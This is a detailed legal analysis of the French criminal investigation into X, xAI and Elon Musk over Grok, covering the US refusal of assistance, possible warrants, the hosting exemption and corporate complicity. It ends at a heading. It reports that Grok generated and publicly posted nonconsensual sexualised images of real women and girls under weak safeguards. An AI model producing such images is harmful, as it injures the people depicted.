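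### Using a criminal case to obtain compliance

Beccuau's stated aim raises a more serious objection than the one about treaties. Criminal law normally punishes people for what they have done, while regulators make companies change how they operate. The European Commission and the Irish regulator are already responsible for enforcing X's duties under the DSA. A prosecutor who searches an office, summons the owner and then invites him to propose "compliance measures" appears to be doing a regulator's work with much stronger powers. Scott describes the case as unconnected to the DSA, and it is separate from the Commission's investigation. But the illicit-platform offence can now depend on a breach of the DSA, so a French criminal court might have to decide whether X broke rules that other authorities are supposed to enforce.

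Defenders of this approach partly accept that description. Writing about Durov's arrest for the think tank Terra Nova, Padis (2024) argued in *Telegram : une arrestation justifiée ?* that the case had nothing to do with freedom of expression and belonged to a developing legal doctrine for regulating communication platforms. French procedure also gives prosecutors some room to bargain. In less serious cases, Article 41-1 of the Code lets them ask an offender to put the situation right instead of prosecuting. A company that fixes the problem early can reasonably hope for more lenient treatment.

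That reasoning works for a missing report or a poor complaints system, but less well for complicity in distributing sexual images of children. If prosecutors have good evidence that X's managers knowingly helped, a promise to improve should not be enough to end the case. If they don't, they are using the threat of ten years in prison to obtain changes they might not be able to win in court. By saying "à ce stade" (at this stage), Beccuau left herself free to take a tougher approach later, but that doesn't resolve the problem.

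The Telegram case suggests that the pressure can work. Sources involved in organised-crime cases told AFP that Telegram cooperated better with the French authorities after Durov's arrest, though these sources had an interest in saying so. But the investigation of Durov continued despite the better cooperation, and judges were still questioning him a year later. This counts against the idea that prosecutors simply drop charges in return for compliance, and it gave Musk little reason to think that cooperating would end his own case.

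## March and April 2026: a report to American regulators, an American refusal and missed interviews

On 17 March 2026, the prosecutor's office sent American authorities two reports about its suspicion that someone had deliberately stirred up the controversy over Grok's deepfakes to raise the value of Musk's companies before a stock-market listing. In April, the US Justice Department refused to help the French investigation, and neither Musk nor Yaccarino attended the interviews scheduled for that month in Paris.

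### The theory about the SpaceX listing

Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime section, sent the two reports, according to Noude. One went to the Justice Department through France's office for international legal cooperation. The other went to French lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, Moho Amer reported in *French Prosecutors* (2026). Le Monde revealed the reports on 20 March, and the prosecutor's office confirmed them the next day.

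Prosecutors said the controversy "may have been deliberately generated" to boost the value of X and xAI before the planned June listing of the merged SpaceX and xAI (BNN Bloomberg, *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*, 2026). They added that this might be criminal and that X was "clearly losing momentum" at the time (Petrequin, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity” in spreading child*, 2026).

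The public evidence consists of Musk's posts and a rise in downloads. Le Monde reported that prosecutors thought several of his posts, which celebrated Grok's "undressing" abilities with rows of emojis, encouraged people to make nonconsensual images. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Both facts fit the theory, but neither shows that Musk was thinking about the listing. They also fit a simpler explanation, that he enjoyed the attention and people were curious.

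American law would also require deception. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that treating shareholders unfairly is not securities fraud unless it involves deception or manipulation. Musk's posts were public, and the downloads were presumably real. Attracting users with an offensive feature may be illegal for other reasons, but it doesn't mislead investors. A fraud case would need more, such as evidence that xAI told investors the January surge reflected lasting demand while knowing that it came from a function xAI was about to restrict.

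Prosecutors would then have to identify the investors. X and xAI had no publicly traded shares in January, so there was no market price to inflate. xAI announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion, but its investors had presumably negotiated most of the terms before the controversy. SpaceX's other shareholders are better candidates, because they had an interest in the price SpaceX paid for xAI on 2 February. Salvioli's *Musk and inflated valuations* (2026) puts xAI's value at $250 billion, despite revenue of only $210 million in the first nine months of 2025. People who bought shares in June are the least likely victims, because the scandal was known worldwide by then.

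On the day of Le Monde's report, a federal jury in California found that Musk had misled Twitter's investors in 2022, when he posted that his purchase of the company was on hold. Twitter's share price fell sharply, and shareholders who lost money could point to particular statements. The French theory is weaker because it has no share price, no shareholders who lost money and no particular statements to point to.

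SpaceX's warnings to investors are also weak evidence against the theory. In a draft prospectus, the company said that the investigations of Grok's images could lose it "access to certain markets", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). It put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). But American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and a 1% rise in xAI's value would have been worth $2.5 billion, so someone could have expected the gains from the publicity to exceed the losses.

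A narrower version of the theory, also only an allegation, is more plausible because it requires only a commercial motive for allowing the images, not a plan to manufacture a scandal and deceive investors. In November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X Corp, alleging that Grok's makers deliberately chose weak safeguards to draw users to a product that was behind its competitors. Virginia said the makers saw a "market opportunity" in sexualised images of real people, including children, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes générés* (2026).

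Nothing public appears to have come of the March reports. SpaceX listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government. Four days later a shareholder group complained to the SEC, but about SpaceX's failure to mention in its filing that xAI's co-founders had left. The French prosecutors did not take up the theory themselves, since none of the nine offences in Beccuau's May statement is market manipulation. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) records that the company offered shares to small investors in France, which gave France some interest in the matter. But the company was American and chose an American exchange, so it made sense to leave the question to the SEC.

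Sending the theory to the SEC was reasonable, but confirming it to the press on such thin evidence was a mistake. It gave Musk another reason to say that prosecutors were pursuing him rather than particular offences.

### The Justice Department's letter

On Friday 17 April, three days before the interviews, the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs sent a letter refusing several French requests for help. The Wall Street Journal reported the refusal the next day. Sultan's Reuters report dates the letter to that Friday. Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026) gives 18 April, probably a confusion with the date of the Journal's report.

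The department justified its refusal by accusing France of using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. It also called the requests "an effort to entangle the United States in a politically charged criminal proceeding".

Brussels Signal reported that the requests included attempts to compel interviews with Musk and X executives. An xAI official told the Journal that the company was "grateful" for the refusal and hoped prosecutors would "terminate their baseless investigation". Musk shared the article and wrote, "Indeed, this needs to stop."

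In February, X had accused prosecutors of ignoring the treaty procedures for obtaining evidence. The April letter shows that they did ask for American help, although it is unclear whether they asked before the search. X was entitled to insist on the treaty. But since the United States has refused to help, X will have difficulty complaining if French judges now rely on their domestic powers.

The Paris prosecutor's office said it had no knowledge of the letter and that the constitution guaranteed "the independence of the judiciary" (Sultan and Hummel, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*, 2026). Its claim not to know of the letter is plausible, because the Justice Department had written to the French justice ministry, not to the prosecutors.

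### How France and the United States exchange evidence

A French prosecutor cannot order someone in Texas to answer questions or hand over documents. Under a treaty France and the United States signed in 1998, the prosecutor or an investigating judge writes a request, which the French justice ministry sends to the US Justice Department. If the department agrees, American authorities carry out the request under American law, for example by obtaining a court order for a company's records. They can let French investigators attend an interview. The Justice Department then sends the evidence back through the French ministry.

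The treaty obliges each country to give "the widest measure of mutual assistance", according to the official summary in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with France on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2000). A country may refuse if the offence is political, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or "other essential interests". Before refusing, it must discuss whether it could help under certain conditions, and it must explain its decision.

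The Justice Department's complaint about a "politically charged" case does not fit the exception for political offences very well, which traditionally covers crimes against the state, such as treason, and crimes connected with an uprising. None of the suspected offences resembles those. A prosecutor's political motive, even if proved, would not turn the possession of child abuse images into a political offence. The department also wrote of interference with an American business, but the same cybercrime section pursued Coco, a French-language chat site whose manager is accused of complicity in spreading sexual images of children.

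"Essential interests" gives the United States a much better argument, because the phrase is vague and the country receiving the request decides what it means. France itself relied on similar wording in *Djibouti v. France* (2008), where the International Court of Justice held that a country has very considerable discretion to refuse under such a clause if it acts in good faith. The court ruled against France only for failing to give Djibouti its reasons. The United States did give reasons, so France would probably gain little from a legal challenge, even if it could find a court to hear one.

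### Does free speech justify the refusal?

The First Amendment restricts American authorities and does not give X a right to break French law in France. But the United States can reasonably decline to use its courts to help punish speech it protects at home. That justifies the refusal more for some offences than for others.

The objection is strongest for Holocaust denial, which is legal in the United States. American courts cannot issue a search warrant for a foreign case unless the conduct would also be a serious crime in the United States. They have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, but a prosecution that targets a view of history would be hard to defend under the First Amendment whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

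The American objection is also strong for the **distortion of X's algorithm**. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, though it did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to what users do. French prosecutors could answer that they are investigating a secret change and not X's opinions. But the original complaints were about political content, and investigating whether a feed favours the right is close to what the First Amendment exists to prevent. Reporters Without Borders has since filed a complaint with the same prosecutors about X policies that it says let disinformation spread. If the prosecutors pursued that complaint, the American objection would become stronger.

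Free speech is much less relevant to the data extraction and illicit platform offences, because taking people's data without permission does not express an opinion, and the First Amendment does not protect offers to sell illegal goods.

The objection has some force for sexual deepfakes, but not much. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images of real people, including ones made with AI. But the images must show nudity or explicit sexual conduct, so the act would not cover most pictures of women in bikinis. A French case about those pictures could therefore punish something that American federal law allows. A case about fully explicit images would not have this problem.

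The objection is weakest for sexual images of minors. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the First Amendment does not protect such material, and in 1990 it allowed states to punish possession. In 2002 it struck down a ban on entirely artificial images because no real child was involved, and French law may go further than American law there. But prosecutors began this part of the case with images that users were sharing on X, and many of Grok's pictures were altered photos of real girls. The lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon also make it difficult to argue that only a foreign government hostile to free speech would pursue X over such images.

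The Justice Department could have offered to help only with the images of minors, on condition that France did not use the material to pursue Holocaust denial or X's algorithm. The treaty lets a country attach conditions to its help and restrict how the other side uses the evidence. The department may have made such an offer privately, or the French requests may have mixed the offences together. If neither happened, a complete refusal was unjustified. France could still test the department's reasons by sending a new request limited to abuse images.

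### What the refusal cost the French case

Investigators mainly lose evidence of what people knew and decided, because most of the relevant executives, engineers and internal records are in the United States. Emails from the Paris office are a poor substitute for questioning, for example, the people who decided to replace X's tool for detecting abuse images.

European law offers only a partial alternative. Since August 2026, a regulation on electronic evidence has let French authorities order online services to hand over users' data through their European offices. That could help identify people who requested or shared illegal images, but the regulation does not cover a company's internal discussions or source code.

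American states may be more useful to French investigators than the federal Justice Department, because their attorneys general do not answer to it and can investigate under their own laws. Brussels Signal reported that French authorities had already shared parts of their file with the attorneys general of California and New York. State lawsuits can also make evidence public. According to Le Fil IA, the complaints by Virginia and Oregon cite safety instructions that told Grok to "presume good faith" and said the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. French judges can read those complaints without asking Washington, though they would need to verify the instructions before relying on them.

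### The interviews of 20 April

Musk and Yaccarino both missed their interviews. Prosecutors said they had "taken note of the absence of the first people summoned" and that it was "not an obstacle to continuing the investigation", according to AFP's *Musk snubs Paris prosecutors’ summons over X, Grok* (2026). X did not answer questions from the Associated Press or Bloomberg, and Yaccarino's new employer, eMed, did not reply when asked whether she would attend. Weeks earlier, Musk had responded to the French authorities by calling them "retards" in a post in French.

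No public report establishes whether the X employees due to appear as witnesses that week did so. Salvioli wrote in March, before the scheduled week, that investigators had already interviewed employees. This could refer to earlier interviews or reflect a misunderstanding of the summonses.

Failing to attend a voluntary interview is neither an offence for a suspect nor evidence of guilt. Musk could have attended in Paris and exercised his right to silence. By staying away, he gave up an early chance to explain himself and to learn more about what investigators suspected. The Justice Department's refusal did not prevent him from travelling to France or sending a written statement.

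His absence still made sense as a legal strategy. Uren, in *Musk Snubs French Authorities* (2026), would have advised Musk not to go, but saw no real chance that he would be arrested like Durov, partly because Durov is a French citizen and Musk has the American government's support. Uren probably understates the risk. French officers can detain foreigners in France and move a suspect from a voluntary interview into custody if the legal conditions are met. American support would have made an arrest diplomatically difficult, but not unlawful.

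The treaty offers less protection than it might seem to. A witness who ignores a summons to the other country must not be penalized, unless the witness later travels there voluntarily, is summoned again and ignores that summons too. This rule would help X's American employees but not Musk and Yaccarino, who were suspects. The treaty also promises safe conduct to suspects who answer a formal summons, but such clauses usually exclude the acts named in the summons, which were the ones Musk had most reason to worry about.

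His absence did little procedural harm to the prosecutors' case. But their "constructive" approach had failed because nobody came to propose compliance measures, and on 6 May they asked investigating judges to take over.

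## Investigating judges take over, May to December 2026

On 6 May 2026, sixteen days after Musk and Yaccarino missed their interviews, the Paris prosecutor's office signed the requisition that put investigating judges in charge of the case. Beccuau announced it the next day. Her office no longer directs the gendarmes. The office remains a party to the case, so it can ask the judges to take particular steps and will argue at the end for a trial or a dismissal.

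The May announcement was less conciliatory than the one in February, when Beccuau had called the investigation "constructive". The Paris prosecutor's office dropped that word and wrote of enforcing the law and protecting victims of crime, though it still wanted platforms to comply with French legislation. It also pointed out "encore une fois" (once again) that the case had started with reports to the authorities, presumably to answer the accusation that it had political reasons for pursuing Musk.

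### Nine offences instead of seven

| February 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complicity in possessing sexual images of minors | Complicity in possessing such images and in distributing them as an organised group | Merged with the next entry |
| Complicity in distributing such images, as an organised group | Covered by the entry above | Merged |
| Sexual deepfakes | Publishing online a sexual montage or AI-generated content showing a person without consent | Wording now follows the Penal Code |
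| Denying crimes against humanity | The same, "facilitated" by Grok | Grok named |
| Fraudulently extracting data from a computer system, as an organised group | The same | None |
| Distorting the operation of a computer system, as an organised group | The same | None |
| Running an illicit online platform, as an organised group | Running an online platform to enable illicit transactions, as an organised group | Purpose added |
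| Not listed | Collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means | New |
| Not listed | Processing personal data without security measures | New |
| Not listed | Violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence | New |

Merging the two entries on images of minors doesn't seem to change what prosecutors suspect. In the French text, complicity still covers both possession and distribution, because the preposition "de" is repeated ("complicité de détention [...] ainsi que de diffusion"). The machine translation that Hendrix published, "complicity in the possession" of the images "as well as the distribution", could be misread to mean that X is now suspected of distributing them itself.

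Newsday and Euronews, which both used Associated Press material, included "disinformation" among the subjects of the case, although it is not on the list. They also described the Holocaust denial allegation as one of complicity, a word prosecutors have not used for that offence.

### The three new offences

Article 226-18 of the Penal Code punishes anyone who collects personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means. The word "unfair" makes the offence broad. In 2006, the Cour de cassation upheld the conviction of a man who gathered email addresses from public web pages to send advertising, because the people whose addresses he took didn't know and so couldn't object. In 2024, it took a similar view of an investigator who compiled publicly available information about individuals for Ikea's French business. X therefore could not defend itself merely by pointing out that most posts on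 its network are public.

The second offence, in Article 226-17, is processing personal data without the protective measures required by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), such as restricting who can see the data. Prosecutors don't have to find a leak if the measures were missing, and a leak alone doesn't prove the offence, since a well-protected company can suffer one too. But they would probably have to show that someone knew the measures were missing, because this article lacks the phrase "including through negligence", which appears in the preceding article.

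Both offences carry up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, or €1.5 million for a company. Regulators could fine X far more, since GDPR fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

Violating the secrecy of correspondence is a lesser offence, with a maximum penalty of one year in prison and a €45,000 fine. Article 226-15 prohibits intercepting, diverting, using or disclosing other people's electronic messages in bad faith. On X, this most obviously applies to direct messages between users, because public posts aren't correspondence. It is less clear whether it applies to private conversations with Grok, because the user is writing to the company's own software and there may be no other person whose correspondence the company could intercept.

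X's scanning of direct messages for child abuse images is probably not the problem. EU law allowed such scanning throughout 2025, and it would be odd for prosecutors to object to it when they suspect that X detected too few of these images.

#### What the new allegations might be based on

Prosecutors have given no facts for any of the three new offences. In their statement, they did not identify the data or messages involved, or say whether the problem lay with X or Grok. They may have added the offences because of material from the February search, but they haven't said so.

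The only public clue is an automated news summary, AllMind AI's *Elon Musk summoned by French prosecutors after 15-month probe*, which lists "unlawful use of sensitive personal data for targeted advertising" among the subjects of the investigation. This is weak evidence, because the summary cites no source and neither of the prosecutors' statements mentions advertising. The claim is at least plausible, since AI Forensics and several other groups complained to Arcom and the European Commission in July 2025 that advertisers on X could target people using sensitive information, such as their political opinions or religion. The DSA forbids platforms to use profiles based on such information for advertising.

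Two other known episodes could fit the new offences, although prosecutors have not publicly connected either of them to the case:

- X used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. After the Irish data protection regulator took it to court in 2024, X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May and August of that year. The regulator opened a further inquiry in April 2025.
- In August 2025, it emerged that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. The chatbot's share button had created public web pages for them, apparently without making this clear to users.

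The first would be unfair collection, while the second is closer to poor security. The older allegation of data extraction may belong with them, since taking users' data for a purpose they never agreed to could be called both extraction and unfair collection.

Prosecutors may also have named the wrong companies for these offences. Under X's privacy policy, an Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company, is responsible for EU users' data, but it is not among the five suspects. Prosecutors would have to show that X Corp or xAI made the relevant decisions. The judges could instead add the Irish company themselves, if its conduct falls within the facts in the requisition.

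### A request for a summons, not a summons

Prosecutors asked the judges to summon the five suspects, hear them and place them all under formal investigation. Some reports mistook this request for the summons itself. Schechner (2026) wrote in the Wall Street Journal article *Elon Musk summoned to France to face criminal charges* that prosecutors were summoning Musk to Paris again. Boing Boing repeated this in *France summons Musk for X criminal charges* (2026).

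Only the judges can send that summons, and the prosecutors' announcement doesn't suggest they had done so. A judge normally sends it by registered letter and gives the suspect between ten days and two months to appear, but there is no deadline for sending it. The judges had just taken over a sixteen-month investigation and had good reason to read the file before questioning anyone, especially as the suspects' lawyers could also read it before the interview.

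### What a warrant could do

If the suspects don't appear, prosecutors want the judges to issue a "mandat valant mise en examen", a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation. Prosecutors did not specify the kind of warrant, but the description fits an arrest warrant (*mandat d'arrêt*). A judge can issue one against a suspect who has fled or lives outside France if the offence carries a prison sentence and the evidence meets the standard for formal investigation. If officers look for the suspect and can't find him, Article 134 of the Code of Criminal Procedure lets the judges treat him as under formal investigation when they decide whether to order a trial.

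Musk therefore can't prevent a trial by staying in Texas. The warrant would also give him the disadvantages of formal investigation without most of the rights. French courts don't regard a fugitive as a party to the case during the investigation, so he couldn't read the file or ask for evidence to be annulled in that time. Musk's lawyers could argue that someone who openly runs a listed company from a known address is not a fugitive. If a court convicted him in his absence with no lawyer representing him, he could generally get a new trial by contesting the judgment.

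#### In France

French officers could arrest Musk or Yaccarino on arrival in France and would normally have to bring them before a judge within 24 hours. The judge could then place them under formal investigation in person. Another judge could order detention, although bail and a travel ban, as in Durov's case, seem more likely for a well-known executive with no criminal record. Schechner reported in May that prosecutors had not so far sought to arrest Musk. They had not sought his immediate arrest, but they had asked for a warrant that could lead to it if he ignored a summons.

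According to Schechner, the same office had already taken this approach earlier in 2026, when it issued arrest warrants for executives of an Australian video website, presumably the streaming platform Kick.

An arrest warrant is of little use against the three companies. Each would appear through a legal representative, and French law allows no more coercion against that representative than against a witness. If no representative appeared, a court could appoint one. Prosecutors nevertheless requested the warrant for all five suspects without distinguishing between companies and people.

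#### In the rest of Europe

The judges could extend the warrant to the whole EU by issuing a European arrest warrant. Courts in other member states decide whether to hand the suspect over, but can refuse only on limited grounds. For certain offences that carry at least three years in prison, including computer crime and the sexual exploitation of children, they can't check whether the conduct would be illegal in their own country.

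This would be a practical problem for Musk, because his car company, Tesla, has a factory near Berlin. Holocaust denial would be a weaker basis for such a warrant. It carries only one year in prison, so countries that do not punish it themselves could refuse to carry out the warrant, though Germany does punish it.

#### In the United States and elsewhere

Beyond the EU, France could ask Interpol to publish a red notice, a request to police worldwide to find a suspect and hold him for extradition. Each country decides what legal weight to give it. Interpol's constitution forbids it to intervene in political matters, and Musk would argue that this case is political. Interpol's rules also generally require an offence punishable by at least two years in prison, which excludes Holocaust denial and the secrecy offence.

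American police do not arrest people based on a red notice alone. France would have to request extradition under a treaty signed in 1996, which requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. The offences involving images of minors are the most likely to meet that test. But the treaty doesn't oblige either country to surrender its own citizens, and Musk and Yaccarino are both American. The US secretary of state makes the final decision. After the Justice Department's April letter, extradition is extremely unlikely under the present administration.

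A warrant probably would not bring Musk before a French judge soon, but it could make travel to Europe risky for him for years.

### Musk's insults and X's silence

On 8 May, Musk responded in French to a post about the new stage of the case. He called the French authorities "faker than a chocolate euro" and added a homophobic insult, according to The Peninsula's *Musk rants at French prosecutors probing his X platform* (2026), an AFP report. The insults are neither an answer to the allegations nor evidence for any of the nine offences, and the judges should ignore them.

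X said less than it had after the search. Neither X nor SpaceX immediately responded to the Associated Press, and X's lawyer, Kami Haeri, did not immediately respond to Reuters. X's February statement remains its fullest answer, but it came before prosecutors announced the three new offences. The warning in SpaceX's listing documents about Grok's images concerns financial risk and doesn't answer the allegations.

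On 13 October, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of orchestrating online harassment campaigns against European leaders, according to Daily Sabah's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026). The accusation was political and was not part of the case.

### A prosecutor's book about a pending case

Johanna Brousse has led the cybercrime section since September 2020, according to the French-American Foundation's *Johanna Brousse*. JC Lattès was due to publish her book, *Cybercombattante* ("Cyber-fighter"), on 2 September 2026. Noude reported shortly before publication that the book describes her standoff with Musk and calls for him to be placed under formal investigation. Her office had already officially requested this in May.

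In the excerpts released in advance, Brousse also writes about the pressure of such cases: "J'ai bien plus à perdre qu'à gagner" (I have much more to lose than to gain). Musk had publicly insulted the magistrates on the case, and Schechner notes that the United States had imposed visa restrictions on five people it accused of taking part in a global censorship effort. A prosecutor in her position could reasonably worry about reprisals.

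An anonymous reader objected, in an insulting comment on Noude's article, that a magistrate's first duty is discretion. The objection is still serious, because French magistrates have a duty of restraint in public and the secrecy of an investigation binds everyone who takes part in it. The exception that let prosecutors announce the February search is harder to apply to a personal memoir than to a press release.

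There are also arguments in Brousse's favour. Magistrates may publish literary works without asking permission. She is a prosecutor, so she is expected to take a side, unlike the judges who now run the case. Her office had published the suspected offences and the suspects' names, so she could write about those without revealing anything secret. The public has an interest in knowing how prosecutors use their powers against large companies.

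The presumption of innocence sets another limit. In *Allenet de Ribemont v. France* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France because senior police officers had told a press conference that a man was an instigator of a murder before any court had tried him. That ruling allows a statement that there is enough evidence to place Musk under formal investigation, but not a statement that he is guilty. If such a statement were made, he would be more likely to obtain damages than an end to the case.

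The book was still a mistake, or at least badly timed. Brousse could have waited until the judges had decided what to do about Musk. Publishing it while her office was asking them to act against him gave X a new reason to say the prosecutors had made the case personal. That criticism applies to her, not to the judges, who must reach their own view of the evidence.

### The state of the case in December 2026

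By early December 2026, seven months after the judges took over, no summons, warrant or formal investigation of any of the five suspects had become public. In early August, Godard relayed press reports that the standoff between the French justice system and X could take a new turn (*La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X*, 2026). Noude's report of 28 August, the latest detailed one on the case, mentions no decision by the judges.

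The lack of news is weak evidence that nothing has happened. Investigations of this size often take years, and the file is secret. A summons to Musk would probably have leaked, but judges have reason to keep an arrest warrant quiet, because a suspect who knows about it will avoid travelling. In the Telegram case, French judges reportedly issued warrants for Durov and his brother in March 2024. The public learned of them only after Durov's arrest that August.

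X could also be contesting the February search without anyone outside the case knowing, because the investigating chamber normally hears such challenges in private. Any of the five suspects would need a formal status in the case before bringing a challenge, which is one practical reason for them to answer a summons. The rules differ for X's French subsidiary because it isn't among the suspects. If it occupied the searched offices, it could apply to have the search annulled starting in August 2026, six months after the search, and would normally have until February 2027 to do so.

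Victims can join a judicial investigation as civil parties before the judges act against a suspect. This gives them access to the file through a lawyer and allows them to request further investigative steps and claim compensation at trial. The child-protection association e-Enfance has announced that it is joining. Women whose photos Grok altered could also join, and their evidence would help the judges determine whether an identifiable person had refused or never given her consent, which the large counts of images couldn't show.

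## Whether X, xAI and Musk can be criminally liable for what Grok produced

In early August 2026, a rumour spread online that French magistrates wanted to treat X as a co-author of its users' offences rather than as a host, meaning a service that merely stores what users post. Godard repeated it cautiously, attributed it to "plusieurs informations de presse" (several press reports), and added that the change could eventually lead to a block on X in France. The rumour's origin is unclear. Neither the prosecutor's office nor the judges have publicly confirmed it, and Noude doesn't mention it in his account of the case three weeks later.

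Parts of the story also make little legal sense. Prosecutors already suspect X of complicity in its users' offences involving images of minors. Under Article 121-6 of the Penal Code, an accomplice faces the same penalty as the main offender, so calling X a co-author instead would not raise the penalty. French courts also don't need a new label for a platform to make it act. On 19 December 2025, a Paris court applied the ordinary rules for hosts to the streaming platform Kick. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it ordered Kick to remove images of the violence against Raphaël Graven, the streamer known as Jean Pormanove, as soon as it became aware of them, or to make them inaccessible from France, with a penalty of €10,000 for each breach.

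The rumour raises the question of whether X can use the legal protection for hosts when its own chatbot made the image.

### What the hosting exemption protects

Under Article 6 of the DSA, a service that stores information "provided by a recipient of the service" is not liable for that information if the service doesn't know it is illegal and removes it promptly on finding out. This hosting exemption covers both criminal and civil liability. France has had a similar rule since 2004. The exemption exists because a network with hundreds of millions of users can't check every post before it appears, and would probably delete a lot of legal material if it were liable for everything users posted.

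Knowledge has to be fairly specific. A host that knows in general terms that some users share abuse images keeps the exemption, but a host that leaves up a plainly illegal image after someone reports it loses the exemption for that image. Convicting a user would not clear X, because several people can be responsible for the same content. Service-public.fr's official guide, *Responsabilité des contenus publiés sur internet* (2024), explains that the content's author can be liable, and so can a host that fails in its own duties.

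A host can also lose the exemption by playing an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. The EU's Court of Justice developed this test in *Google France* (2010). In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), it held that a marketplace takes an active role when it helps sellers promote particular offers or present them better. But in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), it held that YouTube did not lose the exemption merely by indexing videos and recommending them automatically.

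That last ruling is a serious obstacle to treating X as a co-author of everything its users post, because X also recommends posts automatically. Even if prosecutors proved that someone had secretly changed the algorithm to favour certain political views, that would show control over the ranking of mostly legal posts, not knowledge of illegal ones.

The hosting exemption is less secure for claims involving personal data. In *Russmedia* (2025), an unknown person had posted an advertisement on an online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court of Justice ruled that the marketplace could not use the exemption to avoid its own duties under the GDPR. X could face the same ruling if it invoked the exemption against the data protection offences that prosecutors added in May.

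### Why an image made by Grok is different

X's position is much weaker for deepfakes made by Grok than for those users upload, because under the DSA's preamble the exemption does not cover information that comes from the service provider itself. If a user uploads a deepfake made elsewhere, X stores an image the user provided. A user who asks Grok for one provides a sentence and perhaps another person's photo, then xAI's software produces the naked body and Grok's account posts it.

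X could reply that the user supplied the photo and the idea, as someone does when using photo-editing software. The comparison would be persuasive if Grok showed the image only to the user, who then decided whether to post it. But in the replies on X, Grok posted the image publicly, so the user could not see it before everyone else did.

As a more technical defence, X Corp could argue that it merely hosts Grok's account and that xAI, which runs the chatbot, is its user. The DSA withdraws a host's exemption from liability when the user acts under the host's authority or control, but formally xAI controls X Corp, having bought its parent in 2025. A court would still have good reason to reject the argument, because X built Grok into its own service and invited people to use it there. Even if the argument protected X Corp, it would leave xAI exposed to liability.

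In September 2025, a Hamburg court held xAI responsible for a false claim that Grok's account had posted about the finances of Campact, a German campaign group, and issued an injunction against the company. But that was a civil case, in which the court did not need to find that anyone at xAI had intended the falsehood.

Losing the exemption would deprive X or xAI of a defence, but prosecutors would still have to prove that a person or a company committed an offence. No French court has ruled on whether AI output should be treated like human actions, and prosecutors are not treating Grok as a suspect. Arab News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* (2026) therefore went much too far in announcing a precedent that could give AI output "the same legal weight as human actions".

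### Accomplices, companies and managers

Under Article 121-7 of the Penal Code, anyone who knowingly helps someone prepare or commit an offence is an accomplice. So is anyone who gives instructions for it or provokes it by a gift, promise, threat, order, or abuse of authority or power. Somebody must have committed the main offence, but prosecutors don't have to identify or convict that person.

Helping normally requires a positive act, so someone who watches an offence and does nothing is not usually an accomplice. French judges have made exceptions for people who had a duty to prevent the offence and deliberately let it happen. DDG describe the central issue in the X case as whether the platform "enabled, facilitated or failed to prevent" illegal content. Enabling or facilitating an offence can be complicity if the person knows about it, but failing to prevent one usually isn't.

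An accomplice does not have to want the offence to happen. The Cour de cassation made this clear in 2021 in the case of Lafarge, a French cement company suspected of paying armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep its factory in Syria running. The court held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity only has to help while knowing that others are committing them or are about to. The company's motive of staying in business was not a defence.

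The Lafarge ruling helps prosecutors because they would not have to prove that X wanted women to suffer. Keeping a popular feature running for commercial reasons would be enough if managers knew what crimes it was helping people commit. X can answer that Lafarge was suspected of paying groups whose crimes were notorious, while xAI supplied a general tool to millions of people, most of whom presumably used it harmlessly.

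Under Article 121-2, a company is criminally liable for an offence that its "organs or representatives" commit on its behalf. The organs include its board and chief executive, and a representative can be an employee to whom management has delegated real authority. The Cour de cassation generally expects judges to identify the organ or representative who committed the offence, so they can't convict X Corp simply because its systems produced something illegal or because its staff as a whole were careless.

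This rule is hard to apply to software that produces millions of images without anyone looking at them. *L’adaptation du droit pénal aux réseaux sociaux en ligne*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Lorraine, already described the rules on criminal liability as ill-suited to the people and companies involved in social networks. With a chatbot, prosecutors have to identify the person who decided to release a function, set its limits or keep it available.

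X.AI Holdings Corp is not guilty merely because it owns the other two companies. Prosecutors would need to show that someone acted on its behalf. They might be able to do this if the same few people made decisions for the whole group, but the judges would have to examine who each person was acting for.

Under Article 121-1, executives are liable only for their own acts. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Yaccarino as managers "de fait et de droit" (in fact and in law), which is a reason to question them but not a ground for convicting them. Proving that Musk ran X would help show that he had the power to change Grok and could act as the company's representative, but it wouldn't show that he used that power to commit an offence.

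DDG write that an executive can be personally liable for "decisions, omissions or organisational failures" under their control. That is a fair description of negligence offences, such as causing a fatal accident at work, where French courts often expect the head of a business to have enforced safety rules. But it is too broad for offences involving sexual deepfakes or abuse images, which require intent. An executive can run a badly organised company without intending what its chatbot publishes.

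### When French courts have jurisdiction

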